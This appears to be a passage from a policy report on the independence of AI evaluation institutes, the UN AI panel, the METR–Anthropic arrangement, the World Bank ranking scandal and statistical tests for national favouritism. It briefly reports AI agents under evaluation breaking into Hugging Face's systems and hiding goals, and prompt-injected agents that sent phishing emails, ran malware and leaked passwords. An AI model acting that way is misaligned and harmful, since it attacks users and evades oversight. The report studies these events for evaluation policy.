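Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. This was probably the most useful request of the day, because readers can't judge a consensus without knowing how the members reached it.

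Under IPCC-style consensus the United States could have blocked the whole list. Under majority voting its objection changed nothing.

### What the panel had published by late 2026

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first thematic brief on 21 September. Its first full annual report is due in 2027.

Governments had less chance to comment on the July report than they have on Bengio's other report. The co-chairs briefed the General Assembly twelve days before publication, when delegates had not yet received the report. Delegates could respond for three minutes each, or five on behalf of a group. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa told delegates that members agreed easily across national lines, but that consensus among 40 scientists pulls a text towards the centre. She said the July report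 would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Some of the dilution that critics blame on governments at the IPCC also happens among scientists alone. Members of the AI panel declare broad agreement with the report but don't have to endorse every point, and the report's disclaimer about this doesn't record who disagreed with what.

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives specific evidence on hacking. It names Anthropic's Mythos and lists flaws that advanced models had found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best models solved 83.1% of the tasks on the CyberGym benchmark, up from 22.6% a year earlier. The panel was more cautious about biology. It listed the risk that AI will help people outside governments build biological weapons as an evidence gap, because AI is lowering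 the expertise they need by an unknown amount.

The panel named a company again in September, in a brief on how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, that summer. The obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic security, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The members worried more that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing, though they did not predict a severe loss of control.

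In February, Bengio's other report had found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. The two statements don't quite conflict, because the February report was about AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way back, while the September brief was about people being unable to reliably direct or stop a system. But a minister who read only the summaries might think Bengio had changed his mind in seven months.

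Countries get gentler treatment than companies here too. The July report gives the American and Chinese shares of the world's largest AI computing clusters (75% and 15%), which are not embarrassing to either country. But in a passage on elections, it describes a cloned voice of "a sitting Head of State" without naming the person or the country.

### Second-hand evidence

Neither group's report can be more reliable than the tests it summarises, and companies ran many of those tests. In the Safety Report, a chart of how leading models perform on tasks related to biological and chemical weapons uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it can't show whether a Chinese model has reached the same level. The uplift result comes from Anthropic's own documentation. The UN panel's account of the Mythos findings also draws on Anthropic's documents, written when the company was presenting the model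 as a benefit to defenders.

The resulting bias could go in either direction. A company might test its model half-heartedly and report that it is safe, or call it dangerous to advertise its power. There is some evidence of weak testing. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly got some models to show more hacking ability than pre-release tests had found. The evidence on hacking is more reliable than the evidence on biology because academics built most of the benchmarks in the Safety Report's hacking chart, and outsiders can use them.

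Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than it seems. The UN panel cites the Safety Report for its warning that government experts mostly receive the testing data that developers choose to share, so confidence in safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". Besides Bengio, two of the panel's members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. WHO advises medicines regulators to go back to the original assessment, and that advice applies here as well.

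Some mistakes in the UN report probably got through because it was produced in haste. The report puts the rise in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser, from a baseline of 20–30 to 423, at 1,000%. The actual rise is at least 1,300%. The error is harmless and understates the trend, but a round of written comments from governments and outside experts would very likely have caught it.

But authors who don't need government approval can criticise the people who supply their evidence. The sentence about developer goodwill is unflattering to every government that runs a testing institute, and the British and American delegations would be unlikely to approve it unchanged in a line-by-line session.

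### Whether AI needs its own IPCC

In the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries came closest to asking for an IPCC for AI. According to Oweke, they wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence and largely won.

The argument for the developing countries' position is that governments tend to ignore reports they had no part in. Oweke argues that scientists who are completely cut off from governments risk irrelevance, just as scientists who are too close to them lose credibility. In the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, a meeting of all member states adopts the rules on conflicts of interest and report-writing, but the AI panel's members started work without any such rules. The fairness argument for government approval of IPCC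 reports also applies to the AI panel, because most countries can't test a frontier model themselves.

Oweke also provides plenty of evidence against a full IPCC model. Even IPBES takes about three years to complete an assessment, and he notes that the IPCC's approval sessions are getting harder as climate politics gets worse. The Hugging Face brief would probably not have made it through such a session, because it named an American company at a time when Washington opposed the panel's existence, and one determined delegation could have delayed it until it was no longer useful.

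Because governments do not approve these reports, none of them has to defend the text or publicly disown it. The United States can ignore the UN panel's findings on Mythos, which it never approved. Forgoing approval still seems worthwhile for reports on dangerous capabilities, since governments approving the panel's report line by line would probably have removed the model's name. Governments can also act on a report they have not approved. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing did so the day after the Hugging Face brief came out, though nothing shows that the brief prompted them.

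Governments still have some leverage over the UN panel. It depends on voluntary donations, which so far have come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and at the June briefing Bengio asked delegates to keep funding in-person meetings. When the General Assembly reviews the UN's wider digital agreement in 2027, it may also decide whether the panel continues. The panel will publish its first full report that year, so its members will be writing about companies from the most powerful countries while those countries' governments consider whether to keep the panel.

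## Who publishes the findings and who can change them

The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports can include statements that a government dislikes, but they depend on tests that other people run. The government institutes that run many of those tests have less freedom. UK AISI is part of the department that promotes Britain's technology industry, and CAISI is part of the department that promotes American business. Officials who want good news about an AI company may therefore also decide when to release a finding about it and how to describe it in the announcement.

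### Who the institutes answer to

Neither institute appears to have a law protecting its independence. UK AISI is a directorate with no legal existence apart from its department, and its director is a civil servant working under ministers. The Commerce Department set up the American centre in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was able to change its name and purpose by announcement in 2025. He complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

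The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days before officials pushed him out, according to Axios. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The director of NIST then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

The centre still had no permanent head in November. By then officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The story calls the centre "an independent division" of the Commerce Department, but that independence means little if an informal request can change whom the staff report to. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer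 to the president might bring more money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's.

None of this shows that a minister has changed a score at either institute. UK AISI also published an account of its own test agents attacking real people, which a department trying to hide bad news would have had reason to block. But the freedom to publish such findings seems to rest on custom, and a sceptical foreign government cannot know how long that custom will last.

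### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The pause was to last while the government carried out the president's new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

That order also created a classified process for measuring hacking ability, which the Treasury and two security agencies run. The director of one of those agencies, the National Security Agency, decides when to share the testers' results with developers and researchers.

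Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public comparisons let American companies "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The second argument depends on the results being bad for China.

Six weeks after the reported pause, CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Either the pause allowed exceptions or someone granted one. Moonshot was about to release the weights, which was a good reason to hurry, so the publication doesn't prove that the White House was letting through only findings about rivals. But outsiders can't rule that out, because nobody has published the terms of the pause. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

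Stopping a report is harder to detect than editing one. If officials soften a sentence, a tester or partner institute may still have the earlier draft, but readers abroad may never learn that the test took place if officials hold back the whole report. An institute could reduce this problem by publishing which models it has tested and when, even if the results have to stay secret.

### What ministers add to the numbers

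When the American government announced its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it placed a statement from Lutnick above the findings. "The report is clear that American AI dominates," he said, with DeepSeek "trailing far behind". He said DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The measurements support part of Lutnick's statement, since the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. But the statement omits the researchers' caveats, reported in Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, that their findings were preliminary and applied only to the areas they had tested.

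His remark about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence. CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, and those tests provide no evidence about French or Korean models. It is also an odd argument for a government that wants allies to buy American AI, since American models are foreign to those allies.

The Kimi K3 text quotes no minister, and the institutes warn in it that the evaluation is preliminary, but it still reports the American lead first. The last paragraph mentions that four closed models already released to the public had completed the simulated attack, and that this was "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

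Politicians can also use the same institute's work to argue that America's lead is disappearing. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months of 2026 investigating Chinese open models. They cited NIST's finding that a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, and concluded that Americans could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind. CAISI's results could therefore be quoted both by the Commerce Secretary, who wanted to celebrate a lead, and by the committees, which wanted new restrictions.

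NIST can also change a page after publishing it. It released the DeepSeek announcement on 30 September 2025 and updated it on 20 November. It updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August 2026, twenty days after release. NIST did not state on either page what it had changed. The edits may have been as minor as a corrected link. The IPCC requires its authors to list the changes they make to a report after approval, and an AI institute could easily do the same.

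### The critics of the DeepSeek report

Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes AI models with the refusals removed and acknowledges that he has a stake in open models. He argues that the report labelled DeepSeek "adversary AI" without finding a backdoor, spyware or data theft.

He also accuses NIST of blurring the difference between people who use DeepSeek's own app, which sends their prompts to servers in China, and people who download the weights and run the model themselves, which sends nothing to anyone. In his view, counting the downloads while warning about national security makes a safe practice look dangerous.

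Hartford is right about where the data goes, but that doesn't answer the security findings. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their weights, not through DeepSeek's service, so the results describe the model he recommends people download. In a simulation, CAISI planted malicious instructions in the agents' tasks, and the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. An agent that does this on a company's own server can leak the company's secrets even if the Chinese government is not involved.

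Hartford's complaints about missing comparisons are stronger. CAISI included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but left out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral. Including them would have helped show whether the weaknesses were specific to DeepSeek or common to open models.

He also objects to the test of political bias. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI published no matching test of how often American models repeat misleading American claims. A laboratory in Beijing could build that test and probably get the opposite ranking, and both results could be accurate.

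The usual reply to critics like Hartford is that the press release doesn't change the measurements, so anyone who dislikes Lutnick's summary can ignore it and read the scores. This reply is good but limited. Hartford doesn't identify a wrong number, and CAISI later reported results that were inconvenient for its department, such as DeepSeek V4's lower costs.

A government can mislead people with accurate scores by choosing which ones to publish. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST says the centre must also assess American systems, but NIST's account of the plan mentions publishing results only for the Chinese ones. Hartford concludes that the evaluation is industrial policy, which seems about right for the announcement but too strong for the tests.

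The statement probably also did some harm to the people who ran the tests. A reader in Jakarta or Brasília who sees "American AI dominates" at the top of a page has reason to distrust everything below it, including the hijacking results, which they may well need. A ministry could avoid this by publishing its comments separately, a day or two after the technical report.

### What METR may publish about Anthropic

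An evaluator's independence depends partly on whether it may publish at all, what others may remove first, and how long they may delay publication. Governments have published little about the terms their own institutes work under. Some of the clearest terms come from an arrangement between a company and a nonprofit.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants outside evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal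 AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

The first big test of these terms came three weeks later. METR's staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying how quickly the company was improving its models rather than whether a model can do something dangerous, but the publication terms would work just as well for a hacking test.

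METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could state its main conclusions freely. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. A table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

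Readers still can't see the evidence, but they know that it exists, who removed it, why, and how much the conclusion depends on it. They can decide how far to trust METR. The Kimi K3 assessment has no such note, so outsiders can't tell whether a company, a ministry or the testers wanted the American models left unnamed.

METR had also read a private version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested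 that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but it left out most of the uncertainty, and readers learned this only because an outsider had seen both versions.

The two organisations also disagreed in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic three months later, so at least in this case public criticism didn't end the evaluator's access.

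The arrangement has weaknesses. Anthropic invited METR and can presumably decline to invite it again. METR also found that some removals were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and a government could claim the same about almost anything it had classified.

A note about missing evidence also doesn't let other experts argue with the conclusion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of these risks is too young for outsiders to rely on private judgement. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. METR's experience supports this, since much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. The terms should work better for a hacking test, where a model either broke into the machine or didn't, than for a forecast.

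Governments could adopt the same rule for their institutes. Each published assessment would state whether anyone outside the testing team had asked to remove material, which office had asked, and whether the conclusion depended on the removed material. The ministry would have to agree to this before the tests began, because once it had seen the results it would know what it wanted to hide.

### How the World Bank's rankings changed

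Testers could falsify a result without a government ordering them to. World Bank staff altered scores in the *Doing Business* country rankings without any such order.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank's board. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, read 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, found changes to four countries' data:

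| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Three data points, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | A higher score for legal rights and less time to comply with a new tax | Moved ahead of Jordan among the countries that had improved most |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Less time to comply with a similar tax | No change in rank |
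| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left out | Lost nearly two points and its place on the list of top improvers |

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and China was an important contributor. China had ranked 78th the year before, and its officials had complained for months that the ranking did not reflect their reforms. The new edition was going to rank it 85th, because countries ranked near it had improved more.

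On 16 October the team approved the final text and authorised its printing. The next day aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team how to improve China's rank. Staff tried adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. On 18 October the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, took over and rejected that idea for political reasons. The team then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores, but the same rule would have raised other countries too.

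After that, a small group looked for individual data points to change. Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva who had helped found the report, worked with them. They wanted points where there was some "reasonable question" about the right answer and a change would do the "least damage" to the rest of the report. One was a Chinese law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had it, so extra credit for China wouldn't change any other country's score. Three changes like this raised China's score by nearly a point and returned the country to 78th.

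Anyone who wanted to tilt an AI evaluation would probably do it by settling a few doubtful cases in one model's favour. In a hacking test, these might include a run that failed because a test machine broke or an answer that two graders scored differently. Each decision would be easy to defend on its own.

The changes two years later were made for other reasons. Djankov told the team that the report would lose credibility if Jordan, then in economic trouble, came first among the improvers. An employee went to Jordan and found the data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that the rankings measured. Djankov also suspected that Azerbaijan's government had influenced the people who supplied its data, and he overruled staff who had confirmed most of it.

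The investigators found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, though they thought his aides were probably trying to get the result they believed he wanted. They also stressed that they were not accusing Chinese or other government officials of misconduct. The officials complained, and people inside the Bank who needed their goodwill made the changes. UK AISI, which depends on American goodwill for access to models, could face this kind of pressure even if no one in Washington asked for anything.

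Staff reported the irregularities internally only in June 2020, after Djankov had left and more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data. They had believed the instructions came from the top, and many feared Djankov. Staff on short contracts also risked losing their right to live in the United States if the Bank didn't renew those contracts. After the June report, the World Bank paused the next edition and began several reviews. Its board released the investigators' findings on 16 September 2021, according to the World Bank's *Statement on release of investigation into data irregularities* (2021), and the Bank ended the report series.

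The people named in the findings disputed them. Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, in a statement quoted by niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. She also denied asking Djankov to get involved. The IMF's board reviewed the matter that October and reaffirmed its confidence in her. Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's ranking for an instruction to improve it.

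Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 edition and said he had been in London for most of that time. The investigators didn't believe him, because emails and the Bank's door records placed him in its Washington offices. He defended the decision on Azerbaijan as correct, and the investigators acknowledged that some of his changes could plausibly be justified. He had broken only unwritten rules, so staff had no written rule to cite when they objected.

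Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, independent audits, publication of the underlying data and a ban on sharing rankings outside the team before the report was final. They also suggested that senior managers authorise changes of method. That would have restrained Djankov in 2019, but in 2017 the pressure came from senior managers.

The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024. It scores countries by topic but does not rank them overall, so governments have no single position to lobby over. The Bank also publishes the detailed data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. This would expose manipulated arithmetic, but it might not expose a doubtful judgement about a Chinese lending law, because the published data would already contain the altered answer. To catch that, an outsider would need a copy of the data from before the managers saw the ranking.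 AI institutes could easily provide such a copy by giving a partner institute their first complete set of scores and logs before the draft goes to a ministry.

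## How to detect an institute favouring its own country's models

The World Bank's investigators relied partly on staff emails to work out how staff had changed its rankings. A government can't read the emails of another country's AI institute, but it can look for favouritism in the scores if several institutes test the same models, including models from their own countries. No group of government institutes seems to have published results like these for a dangerous capability.

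### Separating favouritism from ability and strictness

When several institutes each test several models, every score has four parts:

score = model's ability + institute's strictness + home favouritism + chance

Strictness is the effect of anything that raises or lowers all of an institute's scores alike, such as a tight token limit or a demanding grader, and is negative for a strict institute. Home favouritism is the extra credit an institute gives a model from its own country. Chance is the random variation between runs.

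Take an invented example in which institutes A and B each have one home model:

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Institute A's score | 60 | 50 |
| Institute B's score | 52 | 54 |

A puts its own model 10 points ahead, while B puts A's model 2 points behind. Strictness can't explain this, because it moves both of an institute's scores by the same amount and leaves the gap between them alone. The true difference in ability is the same whoever does the testing. So apart from chance, the 12 points between the two gaps are A's favouritism plus B's, and the average per institute is

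(60 + 54 − 50 − 52) / 2 = 6 points.

The formula assumes that a stricter institute lowers every model's score by the same number of points. That is wrong when one model is near the top of the scale. Suppose A scores its own model 50 and B's much stronger model 95, while B, which sets a tighter token limit, scores them 38 and 92. The formula yields 4.5 points of favouritism, but neither institute favoured its own model. B's limit cut both models' odds of success by about 40%. Fitting the four parts to the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which CAISI already measures ability, corrects the error.

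### How many tasks it takes

Suppose each score in the first example is the percentage of 41 tasks that the model solved (ExploitBench has 41). With a success rate near one half, the standard error of one score (the typical size of its chance error) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 41), or about 7.8 percentage points. The favouritism estimate combines four scores and halves the result. If the runs are independent, combining the scores doubles the standard error, and halving the result brings it back to about 7.8 points.

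The 95% range for the estimate runs from about −9 to +21 points. If neither institute were biased, the estimate would still be at least 6 points from zero about 44% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each institute would need to run each model on about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.06² ≈ 545 tasks.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula of this kind for comparing two models, including when testers run each question several times.

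A paired design needs much less data. If both institutes use the same tasks, a hard task lowers all four scores, and subtracting one score from another removes most of that effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing because it improves the analysis without requiring more data. The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so the more the scores rise and fall together, the less noisy the difference is.

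Suppose each model solves half of the 41 tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Fixing the tasks reduces the standard error from 7.8 points to 4.7, and making five attempts at each task reduces it to 2.1, which is low enough to detect a 6-point bias. Even if each model had a 50% chance of solving every task, fourteen attempts at each would be enough.

But repeating the same 41 tasks only shows whether the institutes favour their own models on those tasks. One model's prompts may suit some kinds of hacking better than others, so testing for bias across hacking in general requires more tasks. For that test, analysts have to treat each task as one observation, however many attempts it had, because counting every attempt separately makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding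 by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

The same paper uses two checks that would suit institutes. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The true difference is zero, so if the method finds favouritism, the method is faulty. The second is to fix in advance how small a difference counts as no difference. An institute could then claim to be unbiased only if the whole range of plausible values for the difference fell inside that limit. Otherwise it could pass by running too few tasks to detect favouritism.

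### Why two institutes are not enough

Even with thousands of tasks, A and B could not learn which of them was biased. The four invented scores fit each of these explanations perfectly:

| Explanation | A's favouritism | B's favouritism | A's general scoring compared with B's | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are biased equally | 6 | 6 | 2 points higher | A's, by 4 |
| Only A is biased | 12 | 0 | 4 points lower | B's, by 2 |
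| Only B is biased | 0 | 12 | 8 points higher | A's, by 10 |

The explanations even disagree about which model is better, so each government could sincerely accuse the other.

A third institute, C, with no model in the test can show how much A and B each favour their own. Suppose A gives its own model 60 and B's 50, B gives its own 54 and A's 52, and C gives A's model 55 and B's 57. If C is neutral, B's model really is 2 points better. A's favouritism is then (60 − 50) − (55 − 57) = 12 points, and B's is (54 − 52) − (57 − 55) = 0. C's strictness doesn't matter because it affects both of its scores equally.

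An estimate of one institute's bias is noisier than the average for two. With 41 independent tasks, its standard error is about 15.6 points, and detecting a 6-point bias takes about 2,180 tasks. Adding more neutral institutes would reduce the number of tasks needed to about 1,090 at best, because A's own two scores would still vary by chance.

C also has to be neutral in practice. Sports researchers have found judges favouring athletes from allied countries as well as from their own, especially in figure skating during the Cold War. If C depended on A's government for access to new models, C might favour the same models as A and so hide A's bias.

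Three institutes, A, B and C, that each have a home model could detect favouritism without an outsider, because each is a neutral judge of the other two's models. They could calculate A's favouritism twice, once with B as the neutral institute and once with C. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the calculation would be leaving something out, such as an alliance between two of the institutes.

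### When the bias is innocent

Even a reliable 6-point difference wouldn't prove that anyone meant to flatter a model. An institute that often tests the same company's models learns which prompts and tools suit them, so it will draw out their capabilities better than those of foreign models without trying to be unfair. The home model's score may even be the more accurate one, and the error may come from testing the foreign model with too little effort.

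Institutes could separate these causes by exchanging transcripts, prompts and tools. If institute B marked the transcripts of institute A's runs and got 52 where A had got 60, the extra points would come from A's marking. If B agreed with A's marking but got 60 only when it ran the model with A's prompts and tools, the extra points would come from A's set-up. Either good elicitation or deliberate neglect of the foreign model would explain the second result.

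The bias may also be negative, if a government wants its own model to look safe. If A marked its own model down by 6 points and B marked its own up by 6, the average bias would be zero although both were biased. This is another reason to estimate each institute's favouritism separately.

### What figure skating shows

Sport provides the best evidence that researchers can measure home favouritism, because judges from many countries score the same performances, including their compatriots'. Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, fitted a model to scores from the 2022 Winter Olympics, with one term for each performance, one for each judge's leniency and one for whether judge and athlete shared a nationality. The 46 figure-skating judges gave compatriots about 0.27 extra points per element on a scale from −5 to +5, or 0.12 standard deviations. The eight snowboarding judges gave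 compatriots only 0.01 standard deviations extra.

A 6-percentage-point bias on pass-or-fail tasks with a success rate near one half is also 0.12 standard deviations. Braeunig detected a bias of that size using 22,698 skating scores, 1,260 of them for skaters from the judge's own country, which suggests that 41 tasks can reveal little about a bias this small.

Braeunig's review *National bias in international sports judging* (2025) found that 28 of 34 studies reported or suggested favouritism towards compatriots. Half of the 34 did not adjust for some judges being more lenient than others, an omission that can badly distort the result. The 12 studies that used regression to adjust for leniency consistently found favouritism, though not in every sport. Estimates of its size ranged from 13% to 50% of the usual spread among judges scoring the same performance.

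Braeunig thinks familiarity explains much of the difference between the two Olympic sports. Skating judges and skaters come up through the same national clubs, while snowboarders train and compete in an international community. But national federations nominate skating judges, whereas the international federation appoints snowboarding judges, so skating judges may also want to please their federation so that it nominates them again. Braeunig acknowledges that the study can't separate these causes. AI institutes work in conditions closer to skating's, since their testers know their national developers and answer to national governments.

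National averages can also hide differences between judges. Heiniger and Mercier's *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) estimated an average bias of 0.71 for South Korean judges in men's artistic gymnastics and −0.12 for Dutch ones, but both countries had good and bad judges. An AI institute may have a careful team testing hacking and a partisan one testing biology, so a single figure for the institute could be unfair to the careful team.

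### What anonymity did

After an alleged vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge had given which score. In theory this protected judges from pressure, because a federation could no longer check whether its judge had obeyed.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz, writing for Good Authority, estimated that judging biases grew by about 20% after judging became anonymous. But the union also replaced its scoring system, and when measured relative to the spread among judges, the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel fell from 17.8% to 13.7%, according to other Zitzewitz figures reported by Braeunig. The evidence that anonymity increased bias is therefore weaker than the 20% estimate alone suggests.

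Anonymous scoring more clearly prevented outside scrutiny. After the union restored the judges' names for the 2016–17 season, BuzzFeed News used the published scores to identify 16 judges who consistently favoured their own country's skaters, an analysis nobody outside the union could have done while the scores were anonymous. The union later suspended two of them, both Chinese, for national bias at the 2018 Olympics. One was suspended for two years and could not judge at the 2022 Beijing Olympics.

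Zitzewitz also found that figure-skating judges reinforced each other's biases while ski-jumping judges offset them. Later studies of ski jumping disagree about the offsetting, but the risk of reinforcement is a good reason for AI institutes to record their scores separately before they discuss them.

### How measurement laboratories compare results

National measurement laboratories routinely check one another, so that a Brazilian buyer can know that a kilogram certified in Germany is the same as one in Brazil. They do this under *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an agreement among laboratory directors set up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). The agreement is not legally binding, and each laboratory remains wholly responsible for its own results. *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021),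 from BIPM, the intergovernmental bureau that runs the system, gives its coverage as 258 institutes. *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016), from the Working Group on the CIPM MRA Review, counted almost 1,400 registered comparisons.

In a typical comparison, laboratories pass around the same object and each measures it. The rules in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) make it hard to change things unnoticed. The organisers register the comparison in a public database before measuring starts. Each laboratory has six weeks to submit its result, with a full account of its uncertainty.

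If a result looks odd, the organisers ask the laboratory to check for numerical errors but don't reveal how large the anomaly is or in which direction. A laboratory that knew its result was too high would be tempted to look only for mistakes that lowered it. If the laboratory finds no error, the result stands. It generally can't withdraw a bad result unless something outside its control went wrong, such as damage to the object being measured.

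The participants first see a confidential draft with every laboratory named. After a committee approves the report, BIPM publishes it with each laboratory's "degree of equivalence", which is the difference between its result and an agreed reference value, together with the uncertainty in that difference. In the invented AI example, if B's score were the reference, A's score for its own model would have a degree of equivalence of +8 points with an uncertainty of about 22.

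A laboratory that thinks its result was unrepresentative can ask to be compared again with another participant, but the new comparison doesn't erase the old one. If a laboratory's result contradicts what it claims to be able to measure, its regional organisation has 90 days to set out a plan for correcting the problem. If the problem remains after six months, the database greys out the claim.

The Network's joint exercises resemble what measurement laboratories call pilot studies, in which members train or try out a new method. BIPM generally doesn't accept pilot studies alone as proof that a laboratory can measure something. The Network has no equivalent of the next stage, in which named institutes vouch for their results.

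When laboratories compare their measurements of a weight, the agreed reference value is normally close to its true mass. AI testing lacks such a reference because nobody knows the most a model can do. An average of several institutes' scores would penalise whichever institute had elicited the model's capabilities best. A better reference might be the highest score that other institutes have confirmed by reading the transcripts and repeating the runs. Confirmation is needed because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

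### Blind scoring and neutral leaders

Institutes could begin with open-weight models. The American and French institutes could each test OpenAI's gpt-oss and a Mistral model on the same tasks, and Singapore's institute could run the same tests as a neutral party. The organiser would register the tasks, settings and analysis plan before testing begins.

Graders should score transcripts without knowing which model produced them. A third institute could remove the names, shuffle the transcripts and add some duplicates as a null test. Blinding matters most where graders use judgement, for example in deciding whether advice on a chemical process was useful, and less where a program checks whether the model gained access to a computer. Blinding is imperfect because experienced graders may recognise a model from its style or the way it refuses. The people running the tests can't work blind, since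 they have to tailor prompts and tools to the model.

No institute should lead the assessment of its own country's model. Acrobatic gymnastics bars judges from scoring compatriots in finals. This rule is impractical in sports with competitors from dozens of countries, but few countries make leading AI models, so most of the Network's members could serve as neutral leaders. The home institute's score should not determine the headline result, but the institute should still run the tests and publish its score beside the others, because nobody could estimate its favouritism without that score.

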